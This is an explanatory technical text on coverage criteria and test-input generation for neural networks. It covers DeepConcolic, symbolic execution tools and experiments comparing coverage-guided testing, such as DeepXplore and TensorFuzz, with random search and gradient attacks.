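### Steepness, surprise, paths and covariance

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* includes a criterion about how sharply a network's output can change. A function f has a Lipschitz constant c if its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input. For Lipschitz coverage, the tester picks a value of c and a list of input regions. A region counts as covered when the tests include two inputs from it, x₁ and x₂, with

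‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ > c × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where the double bars stand for a distance. In the toy network with b at 1, raising a from 0 to 0.1 lowers the last hidden neuron from 8 to 6.7, which is 13 times the change in the input. If f is that neuron's value, this pair covers its region for c = 10 but not for c = 15. A region can stay uncovered because the tests are poor or because the network really is that steady there. The criterion has no obvious counterpart in program coverage.

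Surprise coverage compares each test with the training data. Kim, Feldt and Yoo, who introduced it, record an input's activation trace, the list of neuron values it produces. In the distance-based version, a test's surprise is a ratio:

surprise(x) = (distance from x's trace to the nearest training trace with the same label) / (distance from that training trace to the nearest one with a different label)

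The label of x is the one the network assigns. If the two distances are 1.2 and 3, the surprise is 0.4. The tester then divides the scale from zero to a chosen maximum into equal buckets:

SC(T) = (buckets that contain at least one test) / (all buckets)

With four buckets between 0 and 2, tests with surprises of 0.4, 0.45 and 1.7 fill two of the four. The arithmetic is the same as for k-multisection coverage, but it applies to whole inputs instead of single neurons. According to Guo and colleagues, the idea is that a good test suite should range from inputs much like the training data to very different ones. Other versions replace the ratio with a likelihood or a different distance measure.

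Neuron path coverage, from 2022, returns to the structure of the network. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that works backward from the output and estimates how much each neuron contributed to it. Linking the most important neurons across layers gives what its inventors call a critical decision path. The structure-based version is

SNPC(T) = (critical decision paths that the tests exercise) / (all critical decision paths)

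The activation-based version measures how thoroughly the tests cover the neurons' output values along each path. These paths are meant to correspond to control and data flow in a program. The paths depend on class labels in the training data, so the criterion does not directly apply to a network that predicts a number, such as a steering angle.

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), from 2023, gives up on dividing values into covered and uncovered ones. It measures how widely each neuron's output varies over the test suite and how the outputs of neurons in the same layer vary together. Both go into a covariance matrix, which has the variances on its diagonal and a covariance for each pair of neurons elsewhere. For a layer l with s neurons and covariance matrix C, the score is

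NLC(T) = sum over layers of (1/s²) × (sum of the absolute entries of C)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two tests give them the values (1, 1) and (3, 5). The variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is 2, so the absolute values of the four entries in the covariance matrix add up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9, and the layer's score is their average, 9/4 = 2.25. Tests that spread the values twice as far from their averages would score 9. The score has no maximum and isn't based on a list of requirements, and researchers disagree about whether it is a coverage criterion.

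None of these criteria refers to the decision boundary. In 2019, Mani and colleagues proposed one that does, called boundary conditioning. It calls for tests close to the decision boundary, where a test counts as close if the network has low confidence in its answer. A pairwise version considers the boundary between each pair of classes separately, which gives 45 boundaries for ten digits.

### Number of requirements and computing cost

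The criteria differ enormously in how many requirements they set for a test suite. The table gives the number for one layer of s neurons that follows a layer of r neurons.

| Criterion | Requirements | If both layers have 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, strong activation or top-k neuron coverage | s | 100 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2s | 200 |
| Sign-sign coverage, and each of its relatives | r × s | 10,000 |
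| K-multisection coverage | k × s | 100,000 for k = 1,000 |
| Every activation pattern of the layer | up to 2ˢ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

The last row corresponds to safety coverage, which Sun and colleagues define as requiring a test for every activation pattern of the whole network, much as path coverage requires one for every path through a program. In surprise coverage, the tester chooses the number of buckets, so that number does not depend on the size of the network.

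The simpler coverage criteria take little computation to measure. For neuron coverage, one run of each test gives every neuron's value, which is then compared with the threshold. The range-based criteria first need a pass over the training data, which is 60,000 images for MNIST and more than 1.4 million for ImageNet. Distance-based surprise requires a search through stored training traces for every test. NLC's matrix grows with the square of the layer's width, from 10,000 entries for 100 neurons to 100 million for 10,000 neurons.

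Finding tests that meet the requirements takes longer. In a longer version of their paper, Sun and colleagues measured how long a linear programming solver took for each attempt to cover a neuron pair. On three small digit classifiers, a call took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds. At 0.7 seconds per call, trying each of the 10,000 pairs in the table once would take about two hours.

They cut the work by keeping only the ten condition neurons with the largest weights for each decision neuron. In the example, this leaves 1,000 pairs and about 12 minutes of solving. On their networks, the reduced list gave similar coverage and a similar share of adversarial examples. For VGG16, a much larger image classifier, they grouped neurons into sets, sampled 2,000 random pairs of sets, and replaced the solver with a gradient-based search.

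### Which criteria imply which

Sun and colleagues call one criterion weaker than another if any test suite that falls short of 100% on the first must also fall short of 100% on the second. Put the other way round, full coverage under the stronger criterion guarantees full coverage under the weaker one. The longer version of the paper proves these relations:

| Full coverage of this | guarantees full coverage of this |
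|---|---|
| Safety coverage | sign-sign coverage |
| Sign-sign coverage | neuron coverage |
| Value-sign coverage | neuron coverage; top-k neuron coverage* |
| Sign-value coverage | k-multisection coverage*; upper-limit boundary coverage* |
| Value-value coverage | k-multisection coverage*; upper-limit boundary coverage*; top-k neuron coverage* |
| K-multisection coverage | neuron coverage |

\* only with a suitable value function

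Tests that achieve sign-sign coverage of a decision neuron also give it neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches between two tests must be on in one of them.

The relations with an asterisk are less impressive than they look, because in their proofs the tester writes the weaker criterion's requirement into the value function. For boundary coverage, a "value change" then means that the decision neuron exceeds its recorded maximum on the second input, whatever its value on the first. A rule such as "the value at least doubles" does not give this guarantee, because a neuron that goes from 1 to 2 satisfies the rule without exceeding a maximum of 4.

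The ordering also assumes an activation threshold of zero. With a threshold of 5, tests could reach all four sections of the example neuron and still leave it uncovered. The ordering does not help to compare test suites with less than 100% coverage either, and Sun and colleagues say that full coverage of all pairs is rare in practice.

K-multisection and boundary coverage do not imply each other. Tests that give the example neuron values of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cover every section without crossing either limit, while a single test at 4.6 crosses the upper limit but covers no section. A tester who cares about both ordinary and unusual neuron values therefore has to measure both kinds of coverage.

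### Which criteria researchers still use

Neuron coverage has remained in use despite many attempts to improve on it. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers October 2017 to April 2025, list nine tools from 2022 to 2024 that generate tests by following gradients. Four try to increase neuron coverage, including three from 2023. The three from 2024 have other objectives, such as neurons' sensitivity to small input changes. Part of neuron coverage's appeal is probably that a tool can pick a neuron that is still off and follow the gradient of its value until it switches on, as DeepXplore does.

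Researchers have since applied Ma and colleagues' ranges to other tasks and other kinds of network. DiverGet, a 2022 tool, looks for inputs on which a network and its compressed version differ most in k-multisection coverage. Rossolini and colleagues (2023) use the recorded limits to judge how far to trust a running network's answer on each new input. Shi and colleagues (2024) adapted boundary and k-multisection coverage to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and applied them to the situations the system encounters and the actions it takes.

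Researchers are also still developing surprise coverage, with two new variants in 2024. One of the newest criteria in the survey, from 2025, builds on the critical decision paths of neuron path coverage. Guo and colleagues found a slight dip in publications in 2021, which they link to growing doubts about the criteria, and a recovery starting in 2022.

Very little of this work concerns language models. The survey lists only one criterion designed for transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. That criterion, from 2022, divides the ranges that values in the attention layers take on the training data into sections, much as k-multisection coverage does. Guo and colleagues add that coverage research rarely deals with generative models of any kind.

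## How a constraint solver generates a test input

A tester can use coverage to find which neurons the tests have not switched on, but not which inputs would switch them on. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* introduced DeepConcolic in 2018, a tool that uses a solver to find those inputs. It works much like DART, but reverses the state of one neuron instead of negating one branch condition.

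### One requirement at a time

The tester supplies a trained network, at least one starting input and a list of coverage requirements, such as "at least one test switches this neuron on". DeepConcolic writes the requirements as formulas about neuron values, so one procedure can serve several criteria:

1. Run the tests through the network and cross off every requirement they already meet.
2. Use the neuron values from these runs to find the test that comes closest to meeting one of the remaining requirements.
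3. Write a linear program, which is a set of linear conditions and a linear quantity to minimise. The conditions describe inputs that meet the requirement, and the quantity is the distance from the chosen test.
4. Solve the program to get a new input.
5. Check that the new input is valid, meaning that it lies within a set distance of an input whose correct label the tester knows.
6. If it is valid, add it to the tests and return to step 1. If not, try again from step 2 until a cost limit runs out, then record the requirement as failed.

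The loop stops when every requirement is either met or failed. A separate test oracle then checks for adversarial examples by comparing the network's label for each test with its label for the nearest known input. The 2018 paper presents this separation as an advantage, because testers of ordinary programs also generate tests first and judge the results afterwards. The separation also means DeepConcolic does not steer its search towards wrong labels.

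For neuron coverage, the tool uses a neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU to measure how close it is to switching on, so a neuron with a sum of −1 is closer than one with a sum of −5. Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so the tool rescales each layer's sums before comparing them. If one layer's sums go down to −10 and a second layer's go down to −100, a sum of −2 in the second layer counts as closer than −1 in the first. For sign-sign coverage, the tool takes a decision neuron and picks the condition neuron whose sum is nearest zero. For neuron boundary coverage, it picks the neuron nearest one of its recorded limits.

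### The linear program

A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear once the tester decides whether it is on or off. If u is a neuron's weighted sum and v is its output, the constraints are:

```
every neuron:   u = bias + weighted sum of the previous layer's v
neuron on:      u ≥ 0  and  v = u
neuron off:     u < 0  and  v = 0
```

DeepConcolic counts a neuron as on when its sum u is exactly zero, which means the neuron is off only when u < 0. Linear programming solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so in practice "u < 0" becomes "u is at most some tiny negative number".

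An activation pattern specifies whether each neuron in the network is on or off, and the constraints then describe every input with that pattern. To switch on a neuron in a later layer, DeepConcolic keeps all neurons in earlier layers in the same state as for the chosen test and flips the target neuron's state. It leaves out the other neurons in the target's layer and all neurons in the layers after it, because they don't affect the target's sum.

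In the toy network from earlier, the input a = 0, b = 1 leaves the middle neuron of the second layer off. That neuron's sum is 17a − 2b while the first layer keeps its pattern of on, off, on, so the program to switch it on is:

```
minimise d, subject to:
  4a + b ≥ 0,  −2b < 0,  b − a ≥ 0      keep the first layer's pattern
  17a − 2b ≥ 0                          switch the target neuron on
  −d ≤ a − 0 ≤ d,  −d ≤ b − 1 ≤ d       stay within d of the old test
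  0 ≤ a ≤ 1,  0 ≤ b ≤ 1                 stay in the permitted range
```

The solution is d = 2/19, or about 0.105, with a at about 0.105 and b at about 0.895. Without a distance to minimise, the solver could return any input in the region, and for an image classifier that could be an image with no recognisable content.

Here d is the largest change to any one input, known as the Chebyshev or L∞ distance. It suits a linear program because "no input changes by more than d" can be written as two linear conditions per input. Straight-line distance is not linear because it squares the changes, and the number of changed pixels is not linear because it jumps by one as soon as a pixel changes.

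The choice of distance also affects which test input the solver generates. Minimizing straight-line distance would give about a = 0.116, b = 0.986. Changing as few inputs as possible would give a = 2/17, or about 0.118, and leave b at 1.

When the tester wants to change as few pixels as possible, DeepConcolic replaces the linear program with a global optimisation search. For Lipschitz coverage, which needs two nearby inputs with very different outputs, it uses a gradient-free search. This search changes one input to increase the difference in outputs, then fixes that input and changes the other. It stops when the difference in outputs is large enough relative to the distance between the inputs, or when it can make no further progress.

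Fixing the pattern of the earlier layers can also make a requirement look impossible when it is not. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the toy network's first layer has the pattern on, off, off. Under that pattern, the last neuron of the second layer has the sum −(4a + b), which is always negative, so the solver finds no way to switch it on. Yet the input a = 0, b = 1 gives the same neuron a value of 8. A program with no solution therefore rules out only one pattern of the earlier layers, and the tester still has to try other starting tests.

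### What each solver call costs

The linear programs get large quickly because each further layer adds variables and constraints. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, ran DeepConcolic on a classifier for small pictures of clothing, and for this reason they restricted the linear programming run to the first layer, which has 21,632 neurons. Ten solver calls took up to 15 minutes with a free solver and raised neuron coverage from 37.49% to 37.84%, an increase of 75 neurons. All ten new images kept the correct label.

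At the same rate, covering the remaining roughly 13,400 neurons would take about 1,800 calls and up to 45 hours. The search that changes as few pixels as possible was much faster, running 100 iterations over three layers in under a minute. It raised coverage from 36.5% to 56.9% and found four adversarial examples.

Sign-sign coverage was even harder to achieve. Its linear programs typically had more than 100,000 constraints, and Berthier and colleagues needed a commercial solver to finish ten attempts in under 15 minutes. Three of the attempts produced a test, bringing coverage to 0.003%. These short demonstrations show how much computation a single test can take, but they are not a fair comparison with random testing.

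### A network with one narrow failure

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 makes it possible to follow the whole search by hand:

```
h1 = ReLU(x − 0.499)
h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)
h3 = ReLU(x − 0.501)
y  = 1000·(h1 − 2·h2 + h3)
```

The output y is zero until x reaches 0.499. It climbs to 1 at x = 0.5, falls back to zero at 0.501, and stays there. If outputs above 0.5 are unsafe, the unsafe inputs lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005, an interval 0.001 wide. The probability that 1,000 uniform random samples all miss this interval is about 0.37. Boundary tests at 0 and 1 also miss it, because y is zero at both.

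Now suppose the tester aims for neuron coverage, starts at x = 0.2, and accepts every input in the range as valid. All three neurons are off at that input. The nearest input that switches on h2 is x = 0.5, where y = 1, so the solver finds the failure.

DeepConcolic's ranking would take one extra step to find the failure. At x = 0.2 the three sums are −0.299, −0.3 and −0.301, so h1 is closest to switching on. The first solver call targets h1 and gives x = 0.499, where y is zero. The second targets h2 and gives x = 0.5, which exposes the failure. The third targets h3, which completes coverage of the three neurons, and gives x = 0.501, where y is zero again.

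If DeepConcolic starts from x = 1, all three neurons are already on, so neuron coverage is 100%. DeepConcolic then stops without solving for another input, and its only test passes.

The same happens from any starting point at or above 0.501, so a run from one random input finds the failure only about half the time. Ten separate runs from random inputs would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of missing it. But putting the same ten inputs into one initial test suite would make the failure less likely to be found, because there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of them is 0.501 or more, which completes neuron coverage before the solver runs.

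Real classifiers can have a similar problem. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe an experiment in which 25 random MNIST images brought neuron coverage close to 100% but did not reveal many kinds of wrong behaviour in the network. A search for higher neuron coverage that starts with those images has almost no neurons left to cover.

The success from x = 0.2 also depended on where the failure was. The output happens to peak exactly where h2 switches on. If outputs between 0.4 and 0.6 were unsafe instead, the tests at 0.2, 0.499, 0.5 and 0.501 would give outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 0. Coverage would be complete and every test would pass, although some inputs between these points would fail.

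A setting in DeepConcolic could also cause a miss. The tester can set a minimum change for each step, so that new tests are not almost identical to old ones. The tutorial gives a default of 0.01 for data other than images, plus some random noise. If the tool strictly enforced that minimum here, the search would move from 0.499 to at least 0.509, past all the unsafe inputs.

### Asking the solver for the failure itself

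The tester can instead add the condition "y exceeds 0.5" to the linear program and try every activation pattern. Three neurons have eight on/off combinations, but h2 cannot be on unless h1 is on, and h3 cannot be on unless h2 is on. That leaves four:

| h1, h2, h3 | Inputs with this pattern | Output y | Unsafe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x below 0.499 | 0 | none |
| on, off, off | 0.499 to 0.5 | 1000(x − 0.499) | x above 0.4995 |
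| on, on, off | 0.5 to 0.501 | 1000(0.501 − x) | x below 0.5005 |
| on, on, on | 0.501 and above | 0 | none |

The second and third programs have solutions, so this search finds the failure wherever the tester starts. If the network had no unsafe inputs, the solver would prove this by finding all four programs infeasible.

Covering all four patterns does not guarantee this. Tests at 0.2, 0.4992, 0.5008 and 1 cover every pattern that can occur, and they all pass, with outputs of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Half of the inputs in each middle region are unsafe, but any input in the region satisfies the coverage requirement.

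Solving for coverage therefore differs from solving for a failure, even though both use the same constraints for the neurons. A coverage search looks for an input that switches on something new, and it finds a failure only if the solver happens to return one. A failure search includes the failure as a condition, so every solution is a failure. However, it has to look in the right activation pattern, and a larger network has far too many patterns to try in this simple way.

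### Searching for a failure along one path

One way to limit the solver's work is to search for a failure only within the activation pattern of a known image. DeepCheck, the tool in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), replaces one pixel with a symbol and keeps the actual values of the others. It then uses Z3, an SMT solver, to search for a pixel value that preserves the image's activation pattern but changes the label.

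This problem is easy to solve because, with the path fixed and only one pixel free, every neuron's sum has the form A + B × pixel, so each condition limits the pixel's value to a range. DeepCheck can try each pixel in turn. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, so for two-pixel changes it helps to estimate first which pixels matter most to the network's decision.

The drawback is that the search cannot leave the original path. In the three-neuron network, a search on the path of x = 0.2 finds only outputs of zero. To find the failure, the tester would have to start between 0.499 and 0.501, which is 0.2% of the input range. The advantage is that adversarial examples found this way are much more similar to the original input than those from other methods, according to *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks* (Schlüter and Nolte, 2022).

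Testers can also reuse a symbolic execution tool made for ordinary programs. *NEUROSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues) translates a trained network into Java, where each ReLU becomes an if-statement. Symbolic PathFinder, one such tool, then analyses the code. The user chooses which pixels to treat as symbols and writes the required result as an assertion, which stops the program with an error if its condition is false.

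In one demonstration, researchers made one pixel of a digit image symbolic and asserted that the label must be 8. After 54 seconds, the tool found that changing this pixel from 0 to 218 (out of 255) made the network label the image as 9. At that rate, trying all 784 pixels individually would take nearly 12 hours.

Much of the engineering in NeuroSPF goes into running a neural network inside a tool built for ordinary Java programs. The original Symbolic PathFinder took 40 minutes to process 100 digit images with one of the two networks and ran out of time after an hour with the other. NeuroSPF reads the weights faster and took 43 and 34 seconds, respectively. A larger network for colour photographs still needed 32 minutes, compared with 0.1 seconds in the usual software. Usman and colleagues say that these times do not show how well symbolic analysis scales, and that making every input symbolic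 will probably not work without special shortcuts.

### Path explosion

Symbolic execution is simpler in one respect for a ReLU network than for most programs. Schlüter and Nolte point out that the translated network has no loops and that every calculation along a path is linear. A tool can therefore combine all the layers on a path into one matrix of weights and one list of constants, instead of storing a formula that grows with each layer.

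The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ paths, a growth that testers call path explosion. Many of these paths cannot occur, as in the three-neuron example. Schlüter and Nolte illustrate this with a small network of two inputs and seven ReLUs, in which only 13 of the 128 combinations correspond to a region of inputs. The number of paths that can occur still tends to grow exponentially. Schlüter and Nolte consider it infeasible to list every path for most networks of practical interest, which have at least 100 neurons.

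*Neural Network Verification with DSE* (Böing, Howar and colleagues) reduces the work by discarding impossible paths early. The method adds one layer at a time and uses the solver to check whether any input can follow each partial path. If none can, it drops that path and every continuation of it. It then checks the required property separately on each remaining path, so many computers can share the work.

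For a network with 19 ReLUs, listing all 524,288 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs before checking any was impractical, but filtering them after each layer worked. A second network had 38 ReLUs and about 275 billion combinations. Finding the feasible ones took 15 hours, and checking one property on them then took 5 minutes and 25 seconds. When given the whole problem at once, MathSAT, a solver that works well on linear arithmetic, took 43 minutes, and Z3 took more than five days.

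The tester can reuse the list of paths to check other properties of the same network. If every property took the same time as the first, the path-by-path method's total time would drop below MathSAT's at about the 24th property. Böing and colleagues describe their implementation as very unoptimized, so that number could fall, but 38 ReLUs is still far fewer than the clothing classifier has in its first layer.

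Most tools therefore explore only some of the paths. DeepConcolic selects one pattern for each requirement, and DeepCheck stays on one path and lets the solver change only one or two pixels. Schlüter and Nolte propose a more general form of partial exploration that stops exploring some paths at an early layer and records where to resume. The tester can then extend a path only if it looks relevant.

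When a tool cannot solve every path, the order in which it tries them matters. PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python, keeps a list of path constraints it has not yet given to the solver. In a neural network, many of these constraints come from numerical calculations that have little effect on the network's decision. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) therefore ranks the constraints by their estimated influence on that decision and solves the most influential first.

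### Targets based on learned features

Another way to guide the solver is to change its target. Guo and colleagues argue that focusing on individual neuron activations limits concolic testing, because these activations give only a shallow picture of what a network does. A feature the network has learned, such as a stroke in a handwritten digit, may involve many neurons.

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues extend DeepConcolic to work with such features. They run the training data through the network and use statistical methods to summarise each layer's neuron values as a few features, each a weighted sum of neuron values. They split each feature's range into intervals and use a probability model to record how often the tests reach each interval. An interval that the tests rarely reach becomes the next target.

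Because a feature is a weighted sum, requiring it to lie between 3 and 5 adds two more linear conditions. The tool starts from the test whose feature value is closest to the target interval and solves for the nearest input that should reach that interval. Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each group, are not linear, but the tool can treat them as linear by assuming that the neuron that was largest for the starting test will also be largest for the new one.

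When Berthier and colleagues ran the solver's new inputs through the real network, the feature value often fell outside the chosen interval, and sometimes it was further away than before. They attribute this to information lost when they reduce many neurons to a few features.

Their published ReLU constraints can also cause a miss. They require only that each neuron's output be at least its sum and at least zero, without fixing the neuron as on or off. In the three-neuron network, this would allow the solver to stay at x = 0.2 and set h1's output to 0.001, although h1 is off there. The solver would then calculate y = 1 and report a failure, while the real output is zero. Running the network at x = 0.2 exposes the mistake, which is one reason to alternate runs with solving.

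Berthier and colleagues tried to bring new inputs closer to their targets by requiring all the other features in the layer to keep their old values. On a network without max-pooling, the new inputs were closer overall, but their improvement over the tests they came from was not noticeably larger. On a similar network with max-pooling, the requirement made hardly any difference.

They also ran the search 360 times, with up to 100 iterations each, using initial suites of 10, 100 or 1,000 images. Between 10% and 60% of iterations produced a new test. Coverage rose in steps and often stayed flat for long stretches, because a test that moves closer to an interval without entering it does not increase coverage. Larger initial suites helped the tool find good starting points, unlike in the three-neuron example, where a larger suite could prevent the search from starting.

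Most of the adversarial examples appeared in the first 30 to 40 iterations, and most came from runs that included intervals beyond the lowest and highest feature values in the training data. Covering these intervals is the closest this method comes to boundary testing, because it requires inputs that give a learned feature a lower or higher value than any training image did.

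## Experiments that compare guided testing with random testing

To find out whether guidance helps, an experimenter has to run guided and random search on the same network, with the same budget and the same definition of failure. Few published comparisons do all of this. Some count covered neurons instead of failures. They also differ in what they call "random", with some making random changes to an image and others picking ordinary images at random from a test set.

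### A million random pairs

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* compares DeepConcolic with random inputs in one experiment, on Lipschitz coverage. Both methods search near a given image for a pair of inputs with a high ratio of output change to input change. The random baseline draws up to 1,000,000 pairs.

On one MNIST image, the highest ratio among the random pairs was 3.23, and most were below 2. DeepConcolic's search reached 10.38, with most pairs between 3.5 and 10. It also did better than random sampling in a test on 50 MNIST images and 50 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

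For this experiment, DeepConcolic used its gradient-free compass search instead of linear programming. The search changes an input in small steps and keeps the steps that raise the ratio.

A simple example shows why such a search does much better than random pairs. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 784 pixel values, and the tester may raise or lower each pixel by up to d. Raising every pixel by d changes the output by 784d, a ratio of 784. In a random pair, some pixels go up and others go down, so most of the changes cancel out. The best of a million random pairs would have a ratio of only about 60. A search that tries raising and lowering one pixel at a time reaches 784 in about 1,600 runs of the network.

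The experiment shows that building on earlier results is better than drawing every pair from scratch. How many network runs this saved is unknown, because the paper doesn't report how many the guided search used.

A high ratio also doesn't mean that the network mislabeled an input. If the largest change in any pixel is 0.1 and the largest change in any label's score is 1, the ratio is 10. But if the correct label started 5 points ahead, both inputs still get the right label. The paper argues that a high ratio indicates a network more vulnerable to adversarial changes, but this experiment does not count wrong labels.

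### DeepConcolic's results without a random baseline

The paper's other DeepConcolic experiments have no random baseline. On MNIST, DeepConcolic started from one random image and reached 97.60% neuron coverage, compared with 80.77% to 82.68% for DeepXplore. DeepXplore's coverage depended on whether it changed the lighting, covered part of the image with one rectangle, or added several small black patches. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 84.98% and DeepXplore 77.56% to 83.25%.

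These runs did not have equal time budgets. DeepXplore finished in seconds, while DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours. High neuron coverage may not require either tool, since 25 random MNIST images covered nearly 100% of neurons in the experiment mentioned earlier.

The paper also reports what share of the tests were adversarial examples. It allowed changes of up to 0.3 in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, or changes to at most 100 pixels.

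| Criterion | MNIST, up to 0.3 per pixel | CIFAR-10, up to 0.3 per pixel | MNIST, up to 100 pixels | CIFAR-10, up to 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | not reported | not reported |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The ranking depends on the images. With the limit of 0.3 per pixel, the share for neuron coverage was about 70 times that for boundary coverage on MNIST, but only a tenth of it on CIFAR-10. The set-ups also differed, since the neuron coverage runs started from a single image, while the others started from 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons. Many neurons never went beyond their recorded limits, so boundary coverage remained limited.

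Some of the adversarial examples were as close to the original as possible, differing in one pixel or by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. But without a random baseline, it is hard to say whether 13.93% is a good result. An obvious comparison would be to add random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to the same images and count how often the label changes.

A wrong output from a neural network does not always make the surrounding system fail. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) used DeepConcolic to test a system that follows vehicles in aerial video, and the system withstood some of the adversarial examples that fooled its networks. The networks detect the vehicles in each frame, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating an object's position and speed, joins the detections into tracks. If the networks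 miss a vehicle in one frame, the filter can continue from its own prediction.

### DeepXplore with and without coverage

DeepXplore uses gradients to change an image, aiming both to make several networks disagree about it and to activate previously inactive neurons. A failure here is a disagreement between the networks.

Pei and colleagues compared DeepXplore's images with equal numbers of adversarial examples and randomly chosen test images. On average, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than the random images and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. The comparison measured only coverage, and it gives a reason to doubt that coverage tracks failures, because adversarial examples are failures by definition but covered hardly more neurons than ordinary test images.

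From 2,000 starting images per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, at an average rate of about one a second on a laptop. Pei and colleagues do not report how many disagreements random changes to the same images would have produced.

They ran DeepXplore with the coverage goal switched off, which helps separate the effect of coverage from the effect of searching for disagreements. The table shows three such comparisons on MNIST, each with 2,000 starting images.

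| Comparison | Disagreements without coverage goal | Disagreements with coverage goal | Neuron coverage without goal | Neuron coverage with goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Adding the coverage goal to DeepXplore's search raised neuron coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 12% overall. DeepXplore's success at finding disagreements therefore seems to come mostly from its gradient search for them.

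Pei and colleagues accept the lower count in exchange for more varied failures, because a tester can easily produce many near-copies of the same failure. Their measure of diversity rose by 7% to 30% when they added the coverage goal. However, it measures how far each new image is from its starting image, not how much the failures differ from each other. A search could score well by making large changes that all expose the same mistake.

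Adding 100 images generated by DeepXplore to the training data of three digit classifiers improved accuracy by 1–3% more than adding 100 random images or adversarial examples. This comparison includes a random baseline, but it does not show whether DeepXplore's coverage goal contributed to the gain.

### TensorFuzz and numerical errors

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) provides some of the best evidence for coverage guidance. The tool keeps a collection of inputs, picks one, and makes a small random change. It then runs the network on the changed input and compares the resulting neuron values with those from earlier runs. If the new values are far enough from all earlier ones, the tool adds the changed input to the collection and can change it again. TensorFuzz uses no gradients or constraint solver.

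Odena and Goodfellow trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation that could return "not a number" instead of a valid result. The classifier was 98% accurate and produced no such errors on the MNIST images. TensorFuzz found an error in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. If those samples were independent, the 3/n rule gives an estimated upper limit of three in a million for the failure rate under this kind of random change.

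Gradients might not help with this failure, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to "not a number". The search for new neuron values was useful without one.

The TensorFuzz paper does not say whether the random search could also build on its earlier changes. If the random search only changed the original images, TensorFuzz had an advantage besides coverage, because its changes could accumulate. A hundred independent noise steps move a pixel about ten times as far as one step, unless the pixel reaches its limit. A better control would also keep changed inputs for further changes, but choose them at random.

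In another experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for failures caused by quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. They compared a 32-bit digit classifier with a 16-bit version. The two gave the same label for all 10,000 MNIST test images. By changing each pixel by up to 0.4, TensorFuzz found disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. Given the same number of changes, random search found no new disagreements.

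When two versions of a network differ only by rounding, they usually disagree only where the scores of the top two labels are almost equal. TensorFuzz's coverage measure can lead the search there indirectly. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the label scores or the layer just before them, and an input with unusual scores may be close to the point where the network's label changes. Searching directly for ties between the top two labels might have worked better, but they did not test this.

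TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours on a small language model trained on Shakespeare. They searched for opening text that made the model repeat itself or produce any of ten forbidden words. Both methods found repetitions, but TensorFuzz produced six of the forbidden words and random search produced one. Each method was run only once.

### Coverage-driven tests and gradient attacks

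Another way to judge coverage guidance is to compare it with gradient attacks, which ignore coverage and search only for inputs that the network mislabels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error. It then moves every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a small random change and repeats this step several times.

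For coverage-guided testing, researchers often use DeepHunter, a tool that transforms images at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them. It uses coverage to decide which images to keep for further changes. *DeepHunter* (2018) argues that a fuzzer without coverage feedback fills its queue with uninformative inputs, which crowd out the interesting ones.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared DeepHunter with two gradient attacks on nine models and four image datasets. It repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, whose only gradient attack was PGD. The networks misclassified a significantly larger share of the gradient attacks' images than of DeepHunter's (p < 0.001).

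Extra computation is unlikely to explain FGSM's advantage, since FGSM needs only one gradient calculation per image. But the methods also differed in how they could change images. On MNIST, the gradient attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3, while DeepHunter also used transformations such as rotation that gradient attacks cannot perform. Yang and colleagues therefore tested one version of DeepHunter that could only adjust pixel values and another that could only move, reshape or blur the image. The two had similar misclassification rates (p = 0.45). This suggests that rotation and blurring do not explain FGSM's advantage, although the size of the changes may still have mattered.

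Yang and colleagues also tested coverage without gradients. They split misclassified images produced by DeepHunter's transformations into those that increased coverage and those that did not, then used each group to retrain networks. The resulting networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures (p-values from 0.079 to 0.487), though a small benefit from coverage remains possible.

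According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier study found that adding a coverage goal to PGD made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples. DeepXplore's disagreements also became less frequent with a coverage goal.

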